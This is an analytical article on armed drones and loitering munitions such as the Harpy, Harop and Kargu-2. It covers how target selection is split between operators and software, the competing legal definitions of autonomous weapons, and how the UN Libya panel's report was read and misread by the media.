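# Armed drones with target-recognition software: what they can do without a human and how they are actually used

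## How a drone attack is divided between operator and software

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that drops a warhead on a target or crashes into the target with it. Usually an operator watches the drone's video and steers, but some models carry software that can take over part of the operator's work, including finding targets. If such a drone hits a truck, nobody can tell from the crater whether the operator or the software chose it. An operator may have followed the truck for twenty minutes and then flown the drone into it by hand. Or the software may have chosen the truck after a crew launched the drone toward a stretch of road and lost contact with it, in which case the crew might not have learned until the next day that it had hit something.

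An attack is an autonomous engagement if the weapon selects and strikes a particular target, such as a truck, without a person first assessing that target. A crew that sends a drone to look for trucks has chosen a type of target, but a person or the software may choose the particular truck. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Sari (2026) argues that target selection is never a single act of choice. People and machines narrow a pool of candidates in stages, and the useful question is who or what performs each stage.

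### The steps of an attack

NATO doctrine divides an attack on a target that turns up at short notice into find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. For a small drone, a better division is launch, navigation, search, detection, classification, selection, approval, final approach and strike.

The crew's choices before launch limit what the drone can do afterwards. They decide whether to attack, which warhead to fit and where the drone may fly. If the drone will search for targets on its own, they also set an engagement area, the zone and time window in which it may search for and strike targets. They then load a target profile, a generalised description (a heat pattern, an outline, a speed, a radar signal) that the software compares with sensor data. Somebody also has to set how close a match must be to count. Software at headquarters may have suggested the area or even the target,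 but Sari distinguishes such decision-support tools from weapons because their output is only advice.

On the way out, an operator can steer the drone through the data link, the radio or cable connection that carries the drone's video back and the operator's commands forward. An autopilot can also steer it, using satellite positioning or matching the ground below to a stored map. Neither kind of steering includes choosing a target. Armies want the autopilot largely because of jamming, radio interference that cuts or corrupts a drone's data link or satellite navigation.

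Next, an operator searches for a target by moving the camera along the road, or software flies the drone in a pattern and scans each frame. A loitering munition, a single-use armed drone that can wait over an area before diving on a target, can prolong the search. The longer it waits, the less useful the crew's knowledge from launch time becomes.

Detection means noticing that something stands out from its background, such as a warm or moving patch. Classification means naming it. An operator does both by eye, probably without experiencing them as two steps. Target-recognition software classifies objects in a sensor image, for example as a tank, a truck or a person. Developers typically train it on a large set of labelled pictures, and for each new object it produces a label and a score for how well the object fits. The score is based only on appearance, so a high score for "truck" doesn't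 indicate who owns the truck or what is in the back.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how much training is enough. The Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, reportedly uses an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 frames. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) calculate that this many frames would make less than ten hours of cinema film, and they doubt that this is enough for a weapon. The comparison is rough, because well-chosen stills vary far more than consecutive film frames.

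In the selection step, an operator chooses which target to hit, for example by tapping one of three trucks on the screen, or the software chooses by applying a rule that somebody wrote earlier. In the approval step, a person looks at the selected object and allows or refuses the strike. Software can skip this step but has no real equivalent of it. As Sari describes the process, a weapon that searches by category treats a good enough match as approval and proceeds.

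During the final approach, the operator can keep flying the drone by hand for as long as the video feed lasts. Terminal guidance software can instead steer the drone over this last stretch, usually to a target that an operator has already chosen. In both cases, a fuze detonates the warhead.

People or software can handle most of these steps, so calling a whole weapon "autonomous" tells a reader very little. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) divides a weapon's functions into trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. In one of its examples, people do the targeting for a precision-guided munition, which moves and triggers by itself. In another, the Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets with motion detectors, but a person controls the trigger.

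### Locking onto a truck, picking a truck, flying to a point

On video, a drone that locked onto an operator's truck and a drone that found its own truck can look identical.

In a lock-on, the operator marks a target, such as a truck. The software stores its image and follows it from frame to frame, so the drone can continue the attack if the link fails or the truck drives away. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), by the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, describes "machine vision" on Russian and Ukrainian drones in these terms, and adds that as of June 2025 such drones could not tell targets apart without a person. A simple tracker does not have to recognise the target as a truck and would follow any other marked object just as well.

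When the software picks the object, it first runs target recognition over everything in view, then locks on without an operator marking the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, makes the same distinction. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) excludes from the category of autonomous weapons those whose only autonomy lies in navigation or in "locking on" to targets that people defined beforehand.

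A drone can lock onto a target and still hit the wrong object. Footage from January 2024 shows a Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition, locked onto an armoured vehicle, then veering off at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. A person had chosen the vehicle and the tracking failed, so the software did not select the debris in any useful sense. In May 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian manufacturer complained that the technology was still "raw", that it had trouble following moving targets, and that the cameras on small first-person-view drones could not recognise a target from 500 metres. Those limits applied to cheap quadcopters at that time, and later hardware may well do better.

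Sales language is little help in telling the two functions apart. The Russian developers of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone, say it strikes targets autonomously after its operators have determined them, which is a lock-on. "Last mile" autonomy, another common phrase, is even broader. Wood and colleagues find that it covers both weapons that make the final selection within limits people have set and weapons that fall back on software when the link to the operator breaks. The second group could include both software that finishes an attack on a truck the operator chose and software that searches for a truck itself.

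Weapons that lock on only after launch can fall into a grey area that better vocabulary would not remove. The operator fires one expecting its seeker to find the intended target. If there is a single truck on an empty road, that expectation is sound and a person has chosen the truck. If the search area is wide enough to include a busy junction, the seeker may acquire any truck there, and Sari observes that the weapon then shades into one that searches by category. The software could be the same in both cases. The difference is how many objects in the area match its target criteria and how much the operator knew about them.

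Flying to fixed coordinates is simpler. A crew can enter a location, launch the drone, and lose the link a minute later, and the drone will still fly there and detonate. It may look fully autonomous to people on the ground because it no longer has an operator, but it did not select the target. If the intended truck has left and a bus has parked in its place, the drone will hit the bus. That error was made by the people who chose the location and chose to rely on old information about it. The absence of a data link is therefore not, by itself, evidence that an attack was autonomous.

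The most autonomous kind of weapon would receive a broad goal and plan its own attack. Sari considers it unrealistic, for now, that a deployed weapon could run the whole process from discovering possible targets to validating them. With the weapons in dispute, which have an intermediate level of autonomy, people choose a category of target and software finds a member of it.

### Capability, permission and use

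Capability is what a weapon can do, permission is what the rules let its users do with it, and use is what the crew and the weapon did in a given attack. Much of the argument about armed drones comes from people using evidence about one of these to answer a question about another.

A hypothetical drone has target recognition, terminal guidance and an approval step that the crew can switch off in a menu. Standing orders forbid switching off the approval step, except over one strip of abandoned farmland between noon and four o'clock.

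At nine in the morning, the software marks a truck on a village road. The operator studies the video, recognises a military fuel truck that a scout reported earlier, and presses the button to strike. The drone could have struck without the operator, but the orders forbade it. At one o'clock, another drone of the same model is over farmland, where the crew is allowed to let it select and strike a target on its own. The link is good, and the operator leaves the approval step on anyway. By five, that permission has expired, but jamming is heavy and a tired crew switches the approval step off. The drone then finds and hits a truck on its own, an autonomous engagement that violates the orders.

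The model did not change during the day. A teardown, the technical examination of a captured or crashed weapon's parts and software, would turn up the same recognition software after all three flights. Unless a log of the flight had survived, it would settle the question of capability and leave the other two where they were. A copy of the orders would have misled an investigator about the five o'clock attack. (How much weight each kind of evidence can bear is a subject of its own.)

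The Turkish Kargu-2 can fly under manual control or operate autonomously, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021). The paper also notes that the UN report on the drone's possible use in Libya did not say for certain that one had killed anyone without human supervision. In drones that have autonomy only as a fallback, it could go unused for most of their service, so an outsider could not tell from the number of such drones how often they operated autonomously.

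### In the loop and on the loop

A human is commonly said to be "in the loop" if a person must approve each strike, and "on the loop" if the weapon proceeds unless a person stops it. On-the-loop supervision is ordinary practice in some settings. The ICRC reports that operators watch almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, and that militaries mostly use these weapons where there are no civilians.

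The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe who can approve or stop an attack, but not what that person can see or how long they have to decide. An operator in the loop might get clear video and several minutes, or a grainy still with a box labelled "truck". Firlej and Taeihagh cite a US delegation to the UN talks, which said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve what the weapon recommends exercises little if any judgment. The delegation was arguing that close control and good judgment are different things, which suited US policy, but the observation is still sound.

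The operator can have very little time to check the software's label. The manufacturer complained that small drones' cameras could not recognise a target from 500 metres. A drone approaching at 100 kilometres an hour would cover that distance in 18 seconds. The software would recognise the target partway through the approach, and the operator would have only the remaining seconds to read the label, compare it with the picture and decide. If the software has also discarded the other objects in view, the operator judges one candidate without knowing what the alternatives were.

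The data link matters even more when a person is on the loop, because the weapon is built to attack unless that person stops it. A supervisor whose video has frozen can't do so, and the attack will go ahead. Under heavy jamming, a system can therefore be "on the loop" by design while nobody supervises its attack. An in-the-loop drone that loses its link should break off, but whether it does depends on whether its makers and users have kept the requirement for human approval.

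### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments and lawyers mostly try to define a kind of weapon, whereas the term "autonomous engagement" describes a kind of attack. The ICRC calls a weapon autonomous if it selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. After a person activates it, the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits the target profile, so the user does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. The weapon need not contain any AI. The ICRC's definition covers mines, some loitering munitions, and the close-in guns that defend ships against missiles. US policy uses a similar definition.

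In 2018, the British government took a narrower view of what makes a weapon autonomous. According to Sari, it distinguished between detecting a target and selecting one. In this view, a weapon that finds objects using parameters set by its controller only detects them. To count as autonomous, it would have to both detect and select targets by its own reasoning.

The two definitions classify the Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun in service since 1980, differently. During an engagement it searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks the result without operator input. The ICRC's definition covers guns of this type. The British reading excluded the Phalanx because people had specified in advance what a target looks like. That reading has some merit, since matching radar returns against preset values does not resemble deliberation. But people write the target criteria for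 every such weapon now in service, so exempting weapons on that ground would exempt nearly all of them. It would exempt even a drone that searches a road network for trucks, and nobody could then be named as having chosen the particular truck it attacks.

Recent UN drafts are consistent with the ICRC's position on this. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if a person has set the parameters of the target. A June 2026 version added an exclusion for systems when the people behind the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. In September, according to an automatic UN transcript, the group's chair explained that a particular formation that personnel have identified counts as such a group, but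 a category within which the system finds its own targets does not. Mines remain a point of difference, since many delegations regard them as outside the definition and an older protocol already regulates them.

The chair also said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition, regardless of what the designers intended. On that reading, the imaginary drone with the menu is a lethal autonomous weapon even at nine in the morning, while its operator is studying the fuel truck. Yet the limit for specific targets seems to exclude it, since a person chose that truck. The chair said only that delegations should read the parts together, and it is not clear how they would classify a drone with a switch. Either way, a government could truthfully report that it had used an autonomous weapon in an attack where a person approved the target.

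The ICRC urged states not to narrow the definition, because all the proposed prohibitions and duties depend on it (*Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). The expert group adopted its final report by consensus in September, according to a later United Nations transcript, but the chair had called the definition a working one, and it is not binding. A conference in November 2026 gave no mandate to negotiate a treaty, as Jurist reported in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), they did not settle its legal status.

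## Harpy and Harop, two related munitions used in different ways

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that attacks radars, fits the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon but probably not the narrower British reading of 2018. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), a state-owned manufacturer, developed it in the 1980s and early 1990s to attack air defences. IAI later built a related munition, the Harop, with a camera and a data link so that an operator could choose the target and call off the attack.

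### How a Harpy finds a radar

An air defence radar has to transmit to detect aircraft, and its transmissions reveal it to anyone with a suitable receiver. The Harpy's seeker is such a receiver. Before launch, the crew chooses a loitering area and loads the frequency bands of the radars it wants to hit. The munition leaves a canister on a truck, flies to the area and circles there. According to *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), the Harpy then searches for signals in the stored bands, and when it finds a match it can home in on the source and destroy it without an operator's direct supervision.

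If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy can break off its attack and go back to circling. IAI advertises that the Harpy can fly for nine hours, so it can wait a long time for the radar to come back on. A Harpy may be useful even if it hits nothing, because an air defence crew that keeps its radar off for safety can't use it to look for aircraft.

The people who launch a Harpy choose an area and a type of target, and the weapon finds a particular radar and attacks it without further approval. Classifying a target is also much simpler than it is on video, where a truck looks different from behind, in rain or under a net. The Harpy's seeker only has to compare a received signal with stored values. But a match shows only that something is transmitting in a certain band. Airports and ships use radar too, so a crew that stores broad bands or chooses the area carelessly could cause a Harpy to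 attack the wrong transmitter. Because the Harpy has no camera, neither the software nor a person can see whether anyone lives next to the intended radar.

The lack of a camera also makes it awkward to use a Harpy in any other way, because an operator asked to approve each strike would have only data about a signal to assess. In the early 2000s, however, IAI developed an add-on data link that let an operator designate targets remotely, so some Harpys may have flown with a person choosing which radar to attack. The newer Harpy NG, which IAI first showed in 2016, covers a wider range of frequencies, and its crew can program it to attack a second target or ditch in a set area if it doesn't find the first.

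IAI's *HARPY* (2025), a sales brochure, calls the munition "fully autonomous and independent" and claims "remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat". It gives no date, place or target for that success, and the Harop's brochure makes the same claim word for word. If the claim is true of the Harpy, the weapon has very probably engaged targets autonomously, since that is its ordinary mode. But Bode and Watts, citing the ICRC, say in a footnote that it is unclear whether systems such as the Harpy have ever been fielded in an autonomous mode. An army may never use that mode, because it can keep a Harpy in storage for its whole service life or fly it only with the data link.

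### What the Harop's camera changed

IAI began work on the Harop in the late 1990s and showed it publicly in 2009. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, described it as a bigger, improved Harpy with a camera and a satellite data link that let an operator select targets while the munition loiters.

Before launch, the crew programs a group of Harops to fly to a holding area on their own. The operator then directs one of them to the target area, looks at the video, selects a target and orders the attack. The Harop tracks the target and dives on it. If the operator aborts, the same munition can try again. Bode and Watts identify four ways people can exercise control: setting the loitering area, redirecting the munition in flight, inspecting the target on video before authorising the strike, and calling off the strike after authorising it. With a Harpy that has no data link, people can only set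 the loitering area.

A Harpy can attack only a radar that is transmitting, but the Harop's camera also lets it attack a radar that is switched off, a tank, a command post or a supply depot. These targets are harder for software to recognise than a radar signal, and a supply depot may look much like a civilian warehouse, so an operator's judgment matters more when attacking them.

It is less clear whether the Harop could attack without an operator. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) lists "autonomous platform operation" followed by "man-in-the-loop attack", which most naturally means that the munition flies itself and a person decides on the strike. But the brochure also describes the Harop as seeking, locating and identifying targets in a designated area and planning its own attack route. This may be loose sales writing that counts the operator as part of the system, or it may mean that software performs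 these tasks before a person is asked to approve the strike. Bode and Watts think that the Harop may be technically able to strike without human assessment, but that its users currently operate it with a person in the loop.

Sources also disagree about whether the Harop can home in on radar signals. Airforce Technology, a trade website, lists an anti-radar homing system alongside the camera, and Bode and Watts class the Harop as an anti-radar munition. IAI's current Harop brochure lists only the camera seeker. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) describes the smaller Mini Harpy as the only loitering munition with both kinds of seeker, which would be wrong if the Harop had both. The Harop that IAI sells today probably has no radar seeker, although earlier versions may have had one.

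### Azerbaijan in 2016 and 2020, India in 2025

During fighting in April 2016 over Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory disputed by Armenia and Azerbaijan, footage appeared to show an Azerbaijani Harop overhead. A spokesman for Armenia's defence ministry said a Harop had hit a bus carrying Armenian volunteers and killed seven of them. Bode and Watts treat this as the suspected first use of a loitering munition in combat. They did not have enough details of the strike to say whether the seven were the first people "killed by a killer robot", in *Time* magazine's phrase.

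An operator probably chose the bus as the target. A bus does not transmit like an air defence radar, so a radar seeker would not have led the Harop to it. The Harop must therefore have used its camera, and according to IAI, the operator picks the target on the video in a camera attack. This is an inference from how the weapon is supposed to work, and it does not show how good the picture was or what the operator believed the bus to be.

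There is more evidence from the war of autumn 2020, but it is more confusing on this question. Azerbaijan had an estimated 50 Harops, along with about 80 Orbiter 1K and 100 SkyStriker munitions, which are also Israeli designs. An Azerbaijani foreign policy adviser called the Harop very effective, and footage from October suggests that one destroyed a radar belonging to an S-300 air defence system. Independent researchers used photographs and video to compile long lists of wrecked Armenian equipment, but the lists do not show which type of munition hit each item.

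Azerbaijan may have used Harops autonomously in one reported operation. According to the analyst Joël Postma, whom Bode and Watts quote, it converted old Antonov An-2 biplanes to remote control and flew them within range of Armenian air defences as bait. When the radars tracked the biplanes, the Harops detected the signals and dived on the source. If the Harops used a radar seeker and no operator chose the radar, they attacked autonomously, as a Harpy does. But the operation would have looked much the same if other equipment had located the transmitting radar and an operator had then steered a Harop to it by camera. Which explanation is right depends largely on whether Azerbaijan's Harops had the disputed seeker, which a video of the explosion would not show.

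There is much less public evidence about India. Hive Security (2026), a blog, refers to reports that India used Harops during its conflict with Pakistan in May 2025. This evidence is second-hand, and even a confirmed sighting of Harops would not show who chose their targets. Given IAI's description of the weapon, the default assumption should be that operators chose them.

### The 2023 catalogue of loitering munitions

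Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions from manufacturers in ten countries. At least 16 states had acquired one or more of them. The catalogue's references date from January 2023, so it is no longer current. It was also never complete, since one estimate they cite is that nearly 24 states were producing such weapons by mid-2022. They left out Iran's Shahed-136, partly for lack of data, and included a few munitions that never entered service.

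Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (2023) is based on manufacturers' brochures, defence ministry releases, news reports, older catalogues and social media posts. Watts and Bode preferred manufacturers and ministries where they could, but manufacturers have reason to exaggerate a drone's autonomy when selling it and may play it down when the United Nations is paying attention. They also caution that they had neither used the weapons nor observed tests of them, and that readers should treat the entries as indicative.

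All 24 munitions appeared to have some autonomous or automated navigation. Most came with assurances that a person stays in the loop. A manufacturer or another source described some form of target or object recognition software for at least eight of them: the Alpagu, Devil Killer, Drone40, Fire Cardinal, Kargu-2, KUB-BLA, Switchblade 300 and Switchblade 600.

The list omits the Harpy, the munition in the catalogue that people most often call autonomous. The Harpy selects radars by their signals, so it needs no software that recognises objects in a picture. Munitions on the list do not necessarily attack by themselves. DefendTex, the Australian maker of the Drone40, said its systems would never acquire and attack a target without a person's authorisation. South Korea's Devil Killer seems never to have won enough orders for series production. Eight is therefore a count of advertised or reported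 recognition functions. It would be a poor estimate of how many autonomous weapons armies had in 2023, and could be too high or too low.

Bode and Watts could not establish whether anyone had used these functions to strike without human approval, because brochures do not contain rules of engagement. They nonetheless concluded that many loitering munitions have a latent ability to find and strike targets without further human intervention. That conclusion is well supported for the Harpy but is closer to a reasonable suspicion for a munition whose brochure mentions little beyond "object recognition".

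Some of the catalogue's entries are uncertain even about hardware. For the Chien Hsiang, a Taiwanese anti-radar munition that resembles the Harpy, the catalogue lists a camera and a radio seeker, but the report lists no camera. The discrepancy matters because a camera might let an operator check the target, and the catalogue was meant to help establish whether an operator can do that.

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) overstates Bode and Watts's findings. It cites them for the claim that at least 14 further models have specifications suggesting that they can autonomously target individual people. Bode and Watts's figure of 14 is for munitions that can carry a fragmentation warhead designed for use against people, and the type of warhead does not show whether a munition can select targets autonomously.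 The 14 also include the Kargu-2, Spike Firefly and Rotem L, which the paper had already mentioned separately, so not all of them are further models.

Later publications have tended to build on this work without repeating the count. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, appeared five months after the report and examined the spread of more complex target recognition. It warned that users may find it harder to understand what would trigger an attack. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* repeats, almost unchanged, the earlier judgment that people usually approve the strikes of loitering munitions, although these weapons appear able to use force without a person.

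### Why radars are the easy case

IAI advertises the Harpy's autonomy on the first page of its brochure, but for the Harop it emphasizes the operator's role. The Mini Harpy carries both kinds of seeker and combines the two approaches. According to an aviation website that Watts and Bode cite, it can attack fully autonomously when it homes in on a radar signal, while an operator guides it by camera against targets that do not transmit. IAI's own descriptions distinguish the two modes less clearly. Its brochure offers "automatic search and engagement" of targets "of all types", while Janes, a defence publisher, quotes a company statement that operators keep control up to the last moment.

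The division still makes sense. An air defence radar emits a signal that few civilian objects share, and it is hard to think of a peaceful reason to own one. Bode and Watts make a similar argument about armoured vehicles, which are unlikely to be in civilian use, and contrast them with bridges and people, whose status depends on circumstances that a sensor may not detect. The status of a truck also depends on circumstances, so even a perfect truck detector would find many trucks that nobody may lawfully attack.

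Recognition also gets worse in the places where mistakes matter most. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reported in 2017 that weapons had been able to acquire targets autonomously since the 1970s, but that their performance fell quickly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but trucks are still common on civilian roads, so the Harpy's record, whatever it is, would be weak evidence that a camera-guided drone could safely find and attack vehicles on its own.

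The common claim that nobody has yet used an autonomous weapon depends on how the term is defined. Under the ICRC's definition, the claim is false even without the Harpy, since mines and some naval guns count. Under the British reading of 2018, it could well be true, because people specify the Harpy's frequencies in advance. A definition limited to weapons with AI would also exclude the Harpy. News reports that called the Kargu-2's alleged attack in Libya in 2020 the first of its kind relied on a narrower definition, usually unstated, such as a drone that picks out people or vehicles by camera.

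The UN experts' draft of June 2026 could classify two Harpy attacks differently, even if both Harpys had identical settings and struck the same radar. IAI's early anti-radar munitions were meant for targets that a crew knew were present but could not locate exactly because they move around. Suppose a crew knows that a particular air defence battery is somewhere in a valley and launches a Harpy to destroy it. The crew has arguably determined the specific target, and the draft excludes systems in that situation. A second crew knows of no battery but sends a Harpy into the same valley to hit any radar in the stored bands. According to the chair's explanation, that crew has chosen only a category of target, so the exclusion would not apply.

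## The Kargu-2 in Libya in 2020

The best-known claim that a drone chose and attacked people by itself concerns the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition with four rotors. It weighs about seven kilograms, a single soldier can operate it, and it can fly for up to half an hour. The claim comes from two sentences in the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), a 548-page document by six investigators who monitored the arms embargo and other sanctions. The panel did not describe any particular Kargu-2 strike, but by early June 2021 some news outlets had used the two sentences to report that an autonomous drone had killed a person for the first time.

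### Tripoli in the spring of 2020

In April 2019, armed groups loyal to Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord. By the end of the year, neither side could advance. Haftar's forces had jets, helicopters and armed drones, which gave them control of the air over most of the country. The government had Bayraktar TB2s, Turkish armed drones that an operator flies from the ground, but Haftar's Pantsir S-1 air defence systems easily shot them down.

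Turkey then intervened on the government's side. After the two signed a military agreement in November 2019, Turkey sent frigates, anti-aircraft missiles and guns, howitzers, and advisers with recent combat experience. On 27 March 2020, Prime Minister Faiez Serraj announced an offensive, Operation Peace Storm. The government retook the western coast in April and had driven Haftar's forces from the outskirts of Tripoli by early June. Howitzers and rocket launchers shelled Haftar's tanks and artillery, and drones attacked his forces as they withdrew.

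### The wording of paragraph 63

In paragraph 63, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya wrote that unmanned combat aerial vehicles "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. It gave the Kargu-2 and "other loitering munitions" as examples. The panel said the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". A fire-and-forget weapon needs no guidance after launch, and "find" implies that it also looks for its target.

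The unmanned combat aerial vehicles were Bayraktars and probably Ankas, another large Turkish drone, and people fly both by remote control. Because the panel wrote "or", its sentence would be true even if Bayraktars had carried out every attack. The panel more likely meant that both kinds of weapon took part, since in the next paragraph it joined them with "and" when describing the "continual harassment" of retreating units. But it did not say that a Kargu-2 had attacked any particular convoy, vehicle or group of soldiers.

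"Programmed to" could mean that the crew chose a setting before launch or that STM, the manufacturer, wrote the software that way. A drone that attacks "without requiring" a data link may still have one, with an operator watching the video. A drone also doesn't need a link to fly to fixed coordinates, or to cover the last stretch after locking onto a truck chosen by its operator. Only the word "find" suggests a drone that searches for its own target, and the panel used it to describe a capability rather than a specific attack.

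The panel's wording gives some support to the stronger reading. In an account of one campaign, it used the past tense and wrote that the weapons "were programmed". Someone copying a brochure would more naturally have written that they can be programmed this way. The panel may have learned how crews set up these particular drones and reported it briefly. If so, it did not say how it knew.

The label "lethal autonomous weapons systems" does not settle whether the Kargu-2s attacked autonomously, because the panel seems to have used it loosely. Its table of arms transfers lists the Kargu-2 only as a "loitering munition", and paragraph 63 can be read as counting all loitering munitions as autonomous weapons. The same table lists a Harpy among the weapons transferred to the government's side. The panel identified it on 6 April 2020 but did not name a state responsible. If a crew launched that Harpy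 in its ordinary mode and it hit a radar, then an autonomous engagement took place in Libya regardless of what the Kargu-2s did. The panel did not describe such a strike, and press coverage concentrated on the Kargu-2.

The panel did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. It mentioned "significant casualties" in paragraph 64, but as worded, the phrase refers to the Pantsir systems, and the panel credited drones and autonomous weapons together with defeating those. Crews may well have died in the Pantsirs, but the paragraph does not show which weapon was responsible.

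The sourcing is thin as well. The sentence about jamming that follows the Kargu-2 passage has its own footnote, citing a confidential source, but the two sentences on autonomous weapons have only the general footnote on the heading of that part of the report. That footnote lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank papers, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary. A reader cannot tell which of these supports the claim about programming. The panel stated that it relied on corroborated evidence, but the pandemic restricted its travel, and its recorded visit to Libya took place in late November 2020, months after the retreat. Turkey gave the panel little or no information about arms supplies.

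The panel's main purpose was to establish whether Turkey had broken the arms embargo, and delivering a Kargu-2 was a violation whether a person or the software chose its targets. Paragraph 63 refers to annex 30, a one-page infographic on the drone in a series that documents such transfers. The table gives 27 May 2020 as the date on which the panel identified the Kargu-2. Most news reports dated the attack to "March 2020". That date apparently comes from Serraj's announcement, since the panel wrote only that the attacks on retreating forces came afterwards.

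### How it became "the first autonomous kill"

The panel's report came out in March 2021, but the Kargu-2 passage became international news only in late May. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, an analysis from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drones and unconventional weapons, and David Hambling with reporting it first. Kallenborn's article appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 20 May. According to NPR, he wrote that "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be the first known killing by an AI-based autonomous weapon.

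Other outlets dropped one or both. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating as fact that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers, and added "if confirmed" only in the next sentence. Military Africa (2021) reported that the drone had chased and killed one of Haftar's soldiers as he tried to retreat, but the panel mentioned no such soldier. A Business Insider headline, which The EurAsian Times reproduced, called the drone "rogue" and said it had hunted a person without instructions. That would have been a malfunction, which the panel did not allege.

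Later accounts also changed the panel's wording. A CNET article excerpted in Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own* quotes the panel but drops the remotely piloted aircraft and the "or" between "engaged by" and the autonomous weapons, without marking the cut. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots has an ellipsis at the same point in its *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*. The Daily Star column *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed* quotes "autonomous mode" as the UN's term, although it is not in the passage. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* says the drones were programmed to attack if they lost contact with an operator, whereas the panel wrote that they did not need contact.

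Some of the coverage was careful, at least below the headline. NPR wrote of a "wartime debut" for autonomous weapons but also told readers that the panel had not explicitly reported a death. Stations ran the story under different headlines. The one at Connecticut Public (2021) was about a first battlefield killing, while the one at WRVO Public Media (2021) didn't mention a killing. NPR also quoted two sceptics. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations was unsure why this had become news, since armies had used loitering munitions for some time. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, noted that the panel had not made clear whether the Kargu-2 was operating autonomously or manually.

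The United Nations declined to comment on the report beyond saying that it had gone to a sanctions committee for review, according to a *New York Times* article kept by the AI Incident Database. No panel member seems to have explained publicly since then what the two sentences were based on, which could have settled some of this. In May 2023, Bode and Watts still found it unclear whether anyone had used the drone in an autonomous mode. Later cases have also been called the "first", including Ukraine's reported tests without an operator and a strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

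### What STM advertised

STM, a Turkish state-owned company, promoted the Kargu as autonomous when it introduced the drone to the Turkish military in 2018. The advertising text in MilitaryLeak's *KARGU Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2018) lists "both autonomous and manual modes", image processing and machine learning for use against a "vehicle, person etc.", and an "autonomous and precise hit". Bode and Watts describe a promotional video from April 2018 in which the drone appears to identify a stationary pickup truck and then strikes it.

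It is hard to tell from such material who was supposed to choose the truck. The same video advertised an ability to "autonomously fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates", which a person chooses. The French analyst Olivier Dujardin studied STM's videos for his Theatrum Belli article *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* and concluded that the software picks out people and vehicles, the operator marks one of them on a tablet, and the drone follows it. Once the operator orders the attack, the drone completes it by itself unless the operator calls it off. A sales department could honestly call this an autonomous hit, although the drone is locking on to a target the operator chose.

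Kallenborn interpreted the advertising more generously, telling George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) that nobody knew whether a crew had used the Kargu-2 autonomously against people, but that the weapon was capable of it. Kallenborn was right that nobody knew, but the claim about the weapon's capability relies largely on STM's own description of a product it was trying to sell.

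STM changed its description of the Kargu after the UN report. In the brochure STM's *Tactical Mini UAV Systems*, navigation is "fully autonomous" but the strike is "fully performed by the operator". In a profile in Armada International's *June/July 2021* (2021), the words "autonomous" and "manual" remain but apply only to navigation, and the operator selects the target and approves the strike. In a press release that July, STM (2021) limited the drone's autonomy "to navigational purposes only". The release, which mainly announced the Kargu's first export order, also credited a "target recognition system", a function beyond navigation, with making the drone effective against moving targets.

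Bode and Watts think that STM changed how it described the drone without changing the drone itself. They are probably right, since nothing in STM's statements suggests that the company removed a function. A more recent STM brochure, *KARGU*, still lists target recognition. It also offers a radio seeker that "can autonomously detect" transmitters, including air defence systems and the controllers of small drones, while a person stays in control of the strike. STM (2025) reported successful field tests of that seeker. The company is thus advertising autonomy again, though for detection and not for the decision to strike.

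### What STM and Ankara denied

Özgür Güleryüz, the head of STM, told Nikkei Asia in June 2021 that the drone could not select a target and attack it unless an operator pushed a button. The operator could also cancel the attack at any time before impact, according to The EurAsian Times's account of the interview. Güleryüz said that STM used autonomous technology for navigation and for telling humans, animals and vehicles apart, which confirms that the drone had software to classify objects. He also said of autonomous technologies in general that "we are not there yet".

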